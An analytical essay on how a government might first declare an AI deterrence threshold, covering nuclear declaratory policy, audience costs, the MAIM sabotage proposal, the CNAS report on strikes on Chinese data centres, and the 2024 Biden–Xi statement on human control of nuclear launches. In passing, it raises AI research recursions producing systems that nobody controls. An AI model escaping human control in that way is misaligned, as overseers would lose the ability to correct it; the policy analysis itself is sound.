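# How a government might first declare an AI deterrence threshold: form, venue and framing

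## What would count as declaring an AI deterrence threshold

An AI deterrence threshold is a level or kind of AI development by a rival that a state says would trigger a response, such as sanctions, sabotage of the rival's computers or, at the extreme, a military strike. States have set similar thresholds for nuclear weapons for decades. Some strategists want governments to set them for AI too, mostly because a country that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be able to dominate every other. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly declared such a threshold. We can therefore only infer what the first declaration would look like (a leader's speech, a doctrine document, a joint statement, a law) from the closest things governments have said about AI and from how they have declared other thresholds.

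Deterrence means persuading someone not to do something by making them fear the consequences. Unlike a wall, it works only through what the attacker expects. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on nuclear strategy, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that military planners traditionally study an enemy's capabilities, but deterrence depends on intentions, and the hardest part is communicating one's own.

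Declaratory policy is what a government says publicly about when and how it would act, as distinct from what it plans or does. The term comes from the nuclear field, where the Nuclear Threat Initiative uses it for public statements about when a state or alliance would consider using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Declaratory Policy and Negative Security Assurances* sorts these statements into "positive" ones, in which a state reserves the option to use the weapons, and "negative" ones, which rule out some uses. Russia, for example, reserves the option to respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory, while China pledges never to use nuclear weapons first.

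A development threshold limits what a rival may build or acquire, such as a nuclear bomb, while a use threshold limits what it may do with something it already has, such as firing that bomb. Enforcing a development threshold is much harder to justify, because the state has to act before anyone has been hurt, on evidence about a laboratory or a data centre. Official talk about AI has so far leaned toward use thresholds. Washington and Beijing have committed more than once to human control over nuclear decisions, as an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point notes, most prominently in the Biden–Xi statement of 2024. These commitments limit what an army may do with AI but not how capable the AI may become.

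### The four-part test

A declaration counts as an AI deterrence threshold if it meets four conditions:

1. A government speaks publicly.
2. It names an AI activity or capability.
3. It addresses a rival.
4. It states or implies a response.

The word "implies" needs to be applied carefully. "All options are open" implies a response, but "We would view this with concern" probably doesn't, unless the same government has used the phrase before and then acted.

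Several recent documents resemble a declared threshold but fall short of one. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) covers a report that urged the United States to start preparing for strikes on Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching artificial general intelligence. The report identifies an activity, a rival and a response, but the official behind it had left government. A Pentagon memorandum of 9 January 2026 is a government document and refers to an "AI arms race", but it does not tell China what not to build. According to *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026), the Secretary of Defense addressed the six-page memorandum to American commanders and agency heads. The arms-race line concerns how quickly the military can replace computer components.

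American policy is also unsettled. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to recommend what the federal government's role should be, according to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026). The task force's brief reportedly includes how the government should respond to AI incidents. That work could grow into a declaratory policy toward rivals, though an incident at an American company is a very different trigger from a breakthrough at a Chinese one.

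### One limit, three wordings

A government can frame the same limit as a threat, a pledge of restraint or a shared prohibition. The three invented declarations below all set a limit of X computing operations on fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design and run the experiments that produce their successors with no person involved.

- Threat: "If China conducts fully automated AI research above X operations, the United States will treat it as a danger to its security and will act to stop it."
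- Restraint pledge: "The United States will not conduct fully automated AI research above X operations."
- Shared prohibition: "The United States and China agree that neither will conduct fully automated AI research above X operations, and that no one else should."

Only the threat meets every part of the test. The pledge is public and names the activity, but it binds the speaker rather than a rival and promises no response. If the speaker adds "for as long as China does the same", the pledge does imply a response, since China can work out that crossing the line would start an American race to catch up.

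A prohibition signed by two governments is addressed to the rival, but it usually doesn't specify what either would do if the prohibited thing happened. If the text added that each party would regard a breach as grounds for sanctions, it would count as declaring a threshold, but it would probably also take much longer to negotiate.

A pledge that fails the test can still have force. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) relays Michael Gerson's argument that promises not to use nuclear weapons first have force because a leader who breaks one faces humiliation, much like someone who breaks a public oath. The blogger wanted to go further and put the promise in an executive order, to make it policy and not just a declaration.

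The form of a declaration is a separate choice from its framing. A leader can give a speech at short notice, but the commitment is tied to that leader personally. Several ministries have usually reviewed a doctrine document, so a rival can assume that the generals have read it, but the next government can replace it. A joint statement needs another government's consent to every word. A law needs a legislature's approval, takes the longest and is the hardest to undo. Most combinations of form and framing are possible. A joint statement is an awkward form for a threat, however, because a government can issue one with its allies but hardly with the rival it means to threaten.

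### Why the form matters

Schelling started from the premise that a government's announcement that it would fight for a distant ally "does not make it true", and that even when it is true, the other side may not believe the announcement because it expects the government to have second thoughts. He argued that the threatening state must put itself in a position where it has to respond, or where not responding would do it too much harm.

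A public statement can help establish a threshold. On 22 October 1962, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba as a Soviet attack requiring "a full retaliatory response". This was hard to reconcile with his administration's policy of proportioning the response to the provocation. Schelling nonetheless thought the announcement itself made full-scale war after a single nuclear explosion somewhat more likely, because officials who heard it that evening would have taken it as policy.

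His example of a more formal commitment is Congress's 1955 Formosa resolution on the defence of Taiwan. He saw the resolution and the accompanying treaty as a ceremony meant for China and the Soviet Union, which created an obligation as well as reporting it. He warned that if Congress did this for every small place it cared about, it "would cheapen the currency". Domestic orders can bind a government even more tightly. A Norwegian directive of 1949 required officers to mobilise against an armed attack with or without a government order, and to assume that any order to stop was false. An AI law that made sanctions mandatory once a rival crossed a line would be a milder version of this.

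Political scientists call the price of backing down an audience cost. In Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, two leaders in a public confrontation choose at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the penalty for backing down grows as the confrontation goes on. Once the crisis has started, the observable balance of military power has no direct effect on who gives way. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to, and Fearon concluded that democracies can signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states. (Autocrats have audiences too, if the elites around them are able to punish a climbdown and foreigners can see that they are.)

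*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders who tie their hands incur a cost only if they fail to follow through, while leaders who sink costs incur them up front, for instance by mobilising troops. For AI, a televised ultimatum would tie hands, while building an expensive capacity to sabotage data centres would sink costs. In the model, leaders do better on average by tying hands, despite a greater risk of war. They also never bluff, though real leaders plainly do, and Fearon listed this as an unsolved puzzle.

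### The rival's arithmetic

A rival holds back if p × C > B, where p is the chance of a response, C is the harm the response would do to the rival, and B is what the rival gains by crossing the threshold. If B = 10 and C = 40, p must exceed 0.25 for the rival to hold back.

The form of the declaration affects p, the probability the rival assigns to a response. Suppose that letting the rival cross would do the declaring state 12 units of harm, and that the state responds only if responding would harm it less. The rival doesn't know how much harm responding would do to the state, and thinks any figure between 10 and 30 equally likely. Then p is 2/20, or 0.10, the expected penalty is 4, and the rival crosses.

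If the state declares its threshold in a form that adds 5 units of embarrassment to doing nothing, it will respond at any cost below 17, so p rises to 7/20, or 0.35. The rival's expected penalty is then 14, and it holds back. An offhand remark that added only 1 unit would have raised p to 0.15, which is too low to deter the rival.

The declaring state gets this by limiting its own freedom. If the rival crosses the threshold anyway and responding turns out to do the state 15 units of damage, it goes ahead with a confrontation it would have preferred to avoid. If responding would do 25 units of damage, it backs down and suffers 17, compared with 12 if it had stayed silent.

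AI makes several of these numbers worse. The chance of a response depends partly on the chance of noticing that the rival has crossed the threshold. American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still doubted it, according to the Modern War Institute essay. No such filter exists for superintelligence, and the essay suggests that recognition is likely to come late and gradually. If the chance of noticing is 0.4, the chance of responding after noticing must exceed 0.625 to keep p above 0.25.

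B may also be enormous. A rival that expects sole possession of superintelligence to be decisive might put B at 50, and then no probability is high enough, because p would have to exceed 1.25. But if the response also destroys what the rival was building, the rival keeps B only when no response comes. The condition then becomes p × C > (1 − p) × B, and a p above about 0.56 is enough. This is roughly the appeal of MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), a proposal for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

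A threat also deters less if the rival fears punishment even when it complies. Schelling insisted in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the harm must appear to depend on the victim's conduct, so a threat needs a matching assurance. If the rival expects a 0.10 chance of sabotage even without crossing the threshold, only the added risk from crossing deters it, and the 0.35 chance that was enough before no longer is.

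Researchers dispute how far leaders can adjust these costs. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) report that an earlier study by Michael Tomz found higher audience costs when a leader backed down after fighting had begun, but no evidence that a president could raise them beforehand through displays of force. That result fits poorly with any theory in which leaders choose the size of their own penalty, and Trager and Vavreck set out to test the question more closely. A declared AI threshold would have most of its effect before any fighting, where Tomz's evidence is weakest.

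Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, objects on different grounds. He argues that states mostly avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. They prefer sinking costs, which leaves them free not to fight. By his account, every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded flexibly enough that a member can stay out of an ally's war without violating it. If he is right, a first AI threshold that threatened force would include an escape clause. He limits the argument to commitments to go to war, so a threat of sanctions could well be firmer, because a mistake would be far less serious.

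### Vague lines and private warnings

A government can also be deliberately vague, a practice called strategic ambiguity. France does this about first use of nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, Pakistani officials have said that a clear red line would let India provoke them just below it. A computing limit would have the same weakness, because a rival could stop slightly short of X or use better algorithms to get the forbidden capability with less computing. Vagueness would also help a state hide that it cannot see into its rival's laboratories.

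By contrast, The Strategist's *The West needs to draw the line on Russian, Chinese grey-zone provocations* argues that Western governments have never defined when sabotage of undersea cables or incursions into NATO airspace require a response, and now face such provocations almost daily. The two positions conflict less than they seem. Pakistan's rival has reason to fear that even a small step might be fatal, whereas Western governments have been vague and restrained for so long that their vagueness reads as permission. A new AI threshold would have no record of either kind behind it.

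A government can be ambiguous about where the line lies or about what it will do if the line is crossed. Schelling used Berlin to illustrate both. The Western sector had precise boundaries and Western troops inside them, and the Soviets did not assault it even though nobody had specified the military response. The Western commitment to the city as a whole was less clear, so when the Wall went up, the West could interpret its obligation leniently, and did. This suggests that a government would do better to be clear about the forbidden activity and vague about the response, although with AI the activity is the harder of the two to define.

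The remaining option is to declare the threshold privately. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, modelled a crisis in which both leaders have domestic audiences, and found that a private threat can be just as compelling as a public one even though it is less credible. Secrecy also lets the target's leader give way without doing so in front of voters or the politburo. There is some archival support for this. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, examined more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63 and concluded that private messages were a more precise channel than public statements, but that material actions shaped leaders' perceptions more than either.

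Private warnings can also fail. In 1950 China tried to tell the United States that it would fight rather than let American forces occupy all of North Korea. The Americans either missed the message or did not believe it, and pushed their troops forward into an exposed position. A private warning about AI would by definition fail the four-part test, so one government may already have given another such a warning even though no public threshold existed in December 2026.

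## What strategists want governments to declare

The best-known case for an AI deterrence threshold is MAIM, the sabotage proposal that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, when the paper came out.

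Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is partly a prediction that if one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that introduced MAIM, held that the leading AI powers were already in this position. It also advises governments to tell each other beforehand what would provoke sabotage and how far it might go. The prediction could come true without anyone taking the advice, since a state can attack a data centre without having announced anything.

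### Why rivals would turn to sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the reasoning six months later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, in answer to critics. A state with sole access to superhuman AI researchers could develop weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including some that neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. Those rivals would have no reason to trust a promise to use the AI peacefully. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the most likely route to such a position is an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research, the activity that the three invented declarations limited. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an unassailable one. It could also produce a system that nobody controls, which would alarm the state's allies as well as its enemies.

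States also have the means to interfere. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes China's perspective. If the United States got far enough ahead, it could use its lead to hold back Chinese AI and build an economic and eventually a military advantage. China would fare no better if the United States lost control of its own superintelligence. Both possibilities give China good reason to watch American laboratories closely.

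### The ladder and the warning

MAIM's responses form an escalation ladder, in which each step is harsher than the last, from covert cyberattacks up to military strikes on data centres. A government might, for example, first corrupt a rival's training run, then openly disable the data centre's cooling, and bomb the building only if the work continued. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to escalate gradually, so that each step shows the rival how worried they are and that they are willing to go further.

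They also want states to explain the escalation ladder in advance. Each government would signal which situations would lead it to threaten more severe sabotage, and link the sabotage to a concrete security interest. Several governments would then discuss where the red lines lie and revise them over time. The two strategists also ask states not to fortify their own AI projects so heavily that others see it as a drastic escalation.

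Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay that appeared the same week as the original paper, argues more bluntly that the United States "must make clear" that any destabilising AI project by a rival, especially one aiming at superintelligence, "will provoke retaliation". For the threat to be credible, America would need more capacity for cyberattacks and closer surveillance of its adversaries' AI programmes.

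This threshold is much wider than a recursion. A Chinese official who read it could not tell which Chinese projects were safe, because "destabilising" could cover almost any large one. The essay also lacks the assurance that Schelling thought every threat needed. It urges the United States to strengthen its own AI industry while threatening other countries' most ambitious projects, and offers nothing to a rival that holds back.

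### Detecting a recursion in time

Several researchers objected to MAIM within months. Hendrycks and Khoja summarise these objections before replying, but because they are defending the proposal, they may not present the objections in their strongest form.

Jason Ross Arnold, writing in *AI Frontiers*, which Hendrycks edits, pointed out that states see little of each other's AI development and that a sudden jump in capability could catch them off guard. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, the American defence research organisation, worried instead that a state with poor intelligence might sabotage a project too early. David Abecassis argued that a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, so a rival would find out too late to act.

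Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. If it were faster, states could use inspections and other transparency measures to commit to an earlier threshold with a wider safety margin. They add that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

If an intelligence agency needs eight weeks to recognise a recursion and its government needs two more to decide on a response, the threat is serious against a recursion that takes nine months but empty against one that takes three weeks. In the second case, the rival probably knows that the threat is empty better than the government making it does.

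Their point about races in general supports the prediction better than it supports the advice. A government that can't see what its rival's laboratories are doing is in danger whether or not it has announced a threshold. But if it has announced one and the rival crosses it unnoticed, the government will also appear not to keep its word, and its next threat will be less credible.

Even with perfect intelligence, "fully autonomous" would be hard to apply. A laboratory could have an employee click "approve" on every experiment its AI systems designed, then claim with some justification that people were still directing the research.

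Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a threshold has to be precise. They note that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. They accept that a threshold can be too vague, and that a threat of sabotage over a term as empty as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not shape a rival's expectations.

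The comparison with the grid is weaker than it looks, because there may be other reasons why nobody has attacked the grid and because the generals were describing a threshold for use, not development. When the power goes out across several states, everyone knows that something has happened, and the argument is over who did it and how bad it was. No comparable event shows that a development threshold has been crossed, so a government that is vague about AI has to decide what its own line means while also finding out whether its rival has crossed it.

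### Whether the rival would believe it

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of IAPS argued that MAIM compares poorly with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff it is named after. Nuclear retaliation is close to certain and its origin is usually clear, while sabotage may fail and the victim may never learn who was responsible. They and Abecassis also doubted that governments would have enough foresight to take aggressive measures against a rival in time.

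Hendrycks and Khoja think this holds MAIM to the wrong standard. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a project preemptively because it sees an imminent threat. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The risk of losing a project can deter a rival even if the rival would never know who had destroyed it. As for foresight, intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology.

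This clashes with their later claim that, if talks fail, an early act of sabotage can itself show the rival that it has crossed a line. Sabotage communicates something only if the victim recognises it as sabotage and connects it with what it was doing at the time. An engineer who blames a ruined training run on a faulty chip has received no message. A warning beforehand would help the victim make the connection to its own conduct, which seems to be the best argument in the debate for declaring a threshold and not just preparing to enforce one.

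The Time essay refers to retaliation, which normally follows an attack. A leader who borrowed its wording would leave a rival unsure whether the United States meant to stop a dangerous project or to punish it afterwards.

Rehman and colleagues also complained that threatening to sabotage another country's AI development is unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the coercion lies in seeking total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but they expect norms to change as security officials grasp the stakes. Until then, a government that declared a threshold would have to persuade its audience that the forbidden activity was dangerous, which Kennedy did not have to do for the missiles in Cuba.

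### Racing and hiding

Rehman and colleagues also argued that even a credible threat of sabotage might not work. A state would lose its programme whether it gave it up or continued and was sabotaged, so it might as well try. Abecassis similarly thought sabotage would do too little harm to a determined rival to deter it.

The earlier calculation for a response that destroys the project assumed a rival that put its gain (B) at 50 and the harm to itself (C) at 40. A chance of response (p) above about 0.56 was enough to deter it. If Rehman and colleagues are right, C is little more than the money already spent. If C is 5, p has to exceed about 0.91, which no government could promise.

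Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if the rival keeps developing AI. By attaching the threat to an especially risky method, a state can push the rival towards a safer one. Suppose that nobody threatens a slower research programme with people still in charge, and that this programme would be worth 20 to the rival. With the risk of sabotage included, the recursion is worth 50 − 55p on average, so it is the worse choice once p exceeds about 0.55, even though C is still only 5.

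The example works only because the threat exempts the slower programme. A threat against every "destabilising" project would put both routes at risk and remove the reason to prefer the safer one. So the narrower threshold that Hendrycks and Khoja suggest should deter better than the one in the Time essay, though it is harder to monitor.

A rival might instead continue the recursion and protect it, by moving the work somewhere secret or hardening the data centre against attack. Hendrycks and Khoja see some benefit in this too, because hardening diverts resources from research, and a rival that fortifies its project while refusing transparency and negotiation reveals its intentions.

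That inference is weaker than they suggest. They describe laboratory security as remarkably lax, so a sensible government would tighten it just to keep out thieves. Once another state has threatened sabotage, tightening security is prudent even for a country that isn't considering a recursion. The declaration would therefore make hardening more common and less informative as a sign that a country is considering one.

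### What Stokes recommended

MAIM's supporters want states to communicate a threshold. Jacob Stokes, the former Obama administration official in Wilkins's article, wants the US government to work out its own threshold first. Stokes is now deputy head of Indo-Pacific security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The executive summary of his report, *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 27 August 2026), lists nine recommendations. The most relevant is an exercise in which officials would work through scenarios to find out when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI.

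Stokes also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and "key performance thresholds" for frontier systems. These are technical measurements for analysts, although a government could later turn one into a public limit. Other recommendations are diplomatic channels with allies and with China that would cover the possible arrival of AGI, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. None of the nine recommendations is to carry out a strike or announce a threshold.

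*鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, reports that Stokes listed diplomatic, espionage, cyber and "kinetic" measures, the last including preventive strikes on data centres before China had AGI. Wilkins quotes his observation that conventional munitions can destroy a data centre, and his suggestion that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. In *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Developpez.com quotes him in French calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

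Much of the press turned this into a plan of attack. Collins (2026) attributed the headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, to the former official. According to WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("mad proposal", 2026), Stokes proposes the strikes outright and Washington must be ready to destroy the sites if a Chinese breakthrough looms. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, also calls the strikes a recommendation. Wilkins writes that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable, but Stokes declines to judge whether or when it will arrive and asks only what would follow if it did.

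Planning a strike is very different from threatening one. Armed forces routinely plan for wars that their governments do not intend to start, and China learns nothing from a classified exercise. But the publicity could reasonably have led a Chinese reader who saw only the headlines to conclude that part of Washington's foreign policy establishment wanted to bomb China, a message that no American official had decided to send.

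Stokes is also less convinced than Hendrycks and his co-authors that the winner would take everything. He thinks a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and might not manage to. If so, B is smaller than MAIM assumes, which would make a rival easier to deter but also weaken the case for risking a war to stop it. He also allows that AGI may arrive so gradually that its stages blur together, and a scenario exercise might well show that Washington could not agree on when China had crossed the threshold.

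At an online event in early September, Stokes said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, said that striking data centres over how China might use them in the future would be reckless in the extreme.

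### A counter-threat from a Chinese commentator

The sharpest Chinese response came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*. According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a report on a Taiwanese news site, Hu wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and against targets in the United States. He said that he did not want a war, and that only the certainty of terrible consequences would prevent one.

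Hu no longer edits the paper and does not speak for the government, but he was proposing a deterrent threat of his own. It would be much easier to enforce than an American threat against a recursion because it sets a use threshold, and China would know at once if someone had bombed a data centre. Covert sabotage would be harder to identify. Hu's warning concerned military attack and does not cover the lowest rungs of the MAIM ladder.

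If Beijing adopted his position, it could cancel out the effect of an American declaration. In the earlier example, a public commitment raised the chance of a response from 0.10 to 0.35. If China's counter-threat added 5 units to the harm Washington expected from responding, that harm would lie between 15 and 35. The United States would still respond if the harm were below 17, but the chance of that would be 2/20, or 0.10 again.

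The commentary on 华侨网 is calmer. It acknowledges that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, and argues that technological competition does not justify war. It describes China's position as keeping military AI under human control and opposing the weaponisation of technology. That position would fit more naturally into a shared prohibition than into a threat.

### Who would speak, and how

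The proposals differ in who would make the declaration, and most leave its form open.

| Proposal | Speaker | Form | Framing | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | United States | Unspecified | Threat | What counts as "destabilising" |
| Hendrycks and Khoja | Any capable state, later several together | Continuing talks, later verified agreements | Threat, developing into a shared prohibition | Who speaks first, and whether in public |
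| CNAS | US agencies internally, diplomats abroad | Scenario exercise and diplomatic channels | Preparation for a possible threat | The summary sets no trigger |
| Hu Xijin, in 蕃新聞 | China | Unspecified | Threat against an attacker | Whether sabotage short of a strike counts |

Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to describing a sequence, in which states begin with deliberately ambiguous red lines, clarify them in talks, and eventually verify each other's compliance. Under that sequence, the first public statement would probably be vague, and the precise version would come later or stay in a diplomatic channel. A leader who followed the Time essay's advice could make the threat in one sentence at a press conference.

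American strategists mostly write for Washington, but by MAIM's logic the state that is behind in AI has the most to fear from a recursion and the most reason to threaten sabotage. According to the commentary on 华侨网, Stokes cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States leads China by some months. The Time essay accepts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might threaten American data centres if the United States approached a recursion first. A rival could therefore set the first AI deterrence threshold, and set it for American companies.

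## Human control of nuclear launch decisions, from US doctrine to the 2024 Biden–Xi statement

MAIM's supporters want Washington and Beijing to tell each other which AI projects they would not tolerate. By the end of 2024, the two governments had made one notable statement on a related subject, the control of nuclear weapons. After President Biden and President Xi met in Lima on 16 November, both sides reported that the leaders wanted human beings to keep control over the decision to use these weapons. American doctrine had included a broader version of this commitment more than two years earlier.

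### The American wording of 2022

A Nuclear Posture Review explains what an American administration's nuclear weapons are for and when it might use them. The Biden administration published its review on 27 October 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). Kimball (2022), in *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals*, complained that the Pentagon had held back the unclassified version for nearly seven months.

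The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (p. 13) commits the United States to keeping a person "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" makes this commitment broad. If satellites detected what might be twelve incoming missiles, people would have to judge whether the signal was real, present the president with options, and transmit the order. The commitment covers each of these steps if it is critical, as well as the decision itself.

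The sentence doesn't mention AI. It comes at the end of a paragraph on accidental and unauthorised launches, after the Pentagon has explained that its land-based missiles are not on hair-trigger alert and that its forces could survive an initial attack, so the president would usually have time to think. The formal declaratory policy is four pages earlier and has nothing about human control. The drafters seem to have regarded the promise as a safety procedure, and they attached no demand that other countries adopt it. (A line about Iran, which "will not be allowed to obtain a nuclear weapon", is much closer to a deterrence threshold.)

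By October, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made the promise public in another form. *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) commits them to "maintain human control and involvement" over the same range of actions. They submitted this working paper, dated 29 July, to a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises only those three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. The commitment is the seventh of nine measures for reducing nuclear risk. It doesn't name AI either, and the three governments described it as long-standing policy.

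Three allies can agree on a joint paper more easily than all five powers can, and this was especially true in the summer of 2022. The paper also condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its "reckless nuclear actions", so Moscow could hardly have co-signed it. The allies had a common text, but it did not include commitments from Russia and China, the two governments from whose promises they would have learned something new.

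### Asking China and Russia to join

The Biden administration spent much of the next two years trying to get them. Before Biden met Xi at Woodside, California, in November 2023, experts told Breaking Defense that nuclear command could be a point of agreement (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023). Joe Wang, who had worked at the State Department and the National Security Council, expected any deal with China to be "low-hanging fruit". The leaders agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI, but neither Biden in his public comments nor the White House in its readout connected AI with nuclear weapons.

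On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly promised that the United States "would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI", according to Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*. His pledge named AI, which the 2022 texts had not. Dean said Washington would welcome similar statements from China and Russia. In a Reuters report carried by The Edge Malaysia, he added that the commitment would be very welcome "in a P5 context", meaning among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers.

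Dean asked rivals to make the same pledge of restraint that the United States had already made, and he attached no penalty to a refusal. This was a polite way to start, but it gave them no reason to act quickly.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva twelve days later for their governments' first formal talks on AI. Beforehand, an unnamed senior American official told Radio Free Asia, in *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024), that the meeting would continue the kind of effort that had kept the Cold War from turning nuclear. However, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists no defence ministry on either side. The American officials came from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce, and the Chinese officials came from the foreign ministry, the science and industry ministries, the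 economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

The two sides also published separate accounts of the Geneva meeting. The American account mentions concern about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese account, published in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), includes a protest against American restrictions on China's AI industry and a call for the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance. Neither account mentions nuclear weapons. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, and that nobody had expected any.

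In the summer of 2024, there was little sign that China would agree to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. In a question to the White House, a reporter later said that Beijing had refused that autumn to sign a Seoul conference text ruling out AI in nuclear launches. The United States meanwhile repeated its own commitment. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, a Biden national security memorandum of October 2024 explicitly addressed AI and nuclear launches. By the time Biden flew to Peru, the United States had made the commitment so often that he could repeat it with Xi without conceding anything.

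### Three texts from Lima

Biden and Xi don't seem to have issued a joint text. The White House (2024) issued a readout, and the Chinese government issued two documents of its own. People often call the result the Biden–Xi "statement", and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, also used that word.

The Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is timestamped 08:28 on 17 November. The ministry spokesperson's overview, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), followed at 12:04. The three texts compare as follows.

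| Subject | White House readout | Chinese readout, 08:28 | Chinese overview, 12:04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI talks and UN resolutions | "Candid and constructive" talks; each country co-sponsored the other's resolution | Same | Same |
| AI risk and safety | Leaders affirmed the need to address risks and improve safety | Absent | Leaders affirmed the need to deal with risks and "make AI safer" |
| International cooperation and AI "for good" | Present | Present | Present |
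| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders "affirmed" the need | Leaders "stressed" the need | Leaders "affirmed" the need |
| Military AI | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | Take "a prudent and responsible attitude" |
| Technology controls | Biden will keep advanced US technology from undermining national security | Xi objects to "small yard, high fences" | Xi objects, under the heading of US "suppression" |
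| Cyberattacks | Biden raises Chinese attacks on civilian infrastructure | Xi says there is no evidence of them | Same as the readout |

The overview's passage on AI matches the American text almost phrase for phrase. Independent translators would be unlikely to produce such similar wording, so officials had probably agreed on the sentences in advance. A reporter suggested this to Sullivan, who answered only that the two sides "did not have this agreement at Woodside" and had it now.

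The gaps in the earlier Chinese readout may mean very little. Somebody condensing a long meeting could have cut two lines about AI without being told to, and the ministry restored them within four hours. But the earlier readout kept the nuclear sentence, so until then a reader who relied on Beijing's account would have thought the presidents had agreed on human control of nuclear launches but not on the safety of AI systems or caution in military AI. With a joint statement, neither government could have first published a shorter version as the record.

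The two English-language readouts don't mention AI in the sentence on nuclear weapons, so readers have to infer the connection from the surrounding sentences. The overview covers the nuclear point and military AI in a single sentence. In the Chinese-language readout, which a newspaper printed on 18 November, the nuclear point is a clause in a long sentence about AI governance, so it clearly refers to AI.

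The wording is also narrower than the Western promise of 2022, which covered informing and executing the decision as well. The presidents endorsed human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the twelve-missile example, an AI system could identify the missiles, rank the president's options and send out the launch order without breaching the words agreed in Lima, as long as the president made the choice. A president with eight minutes to decide and a machine reporting 98 per cent confidence would be in control only in a limited sense.

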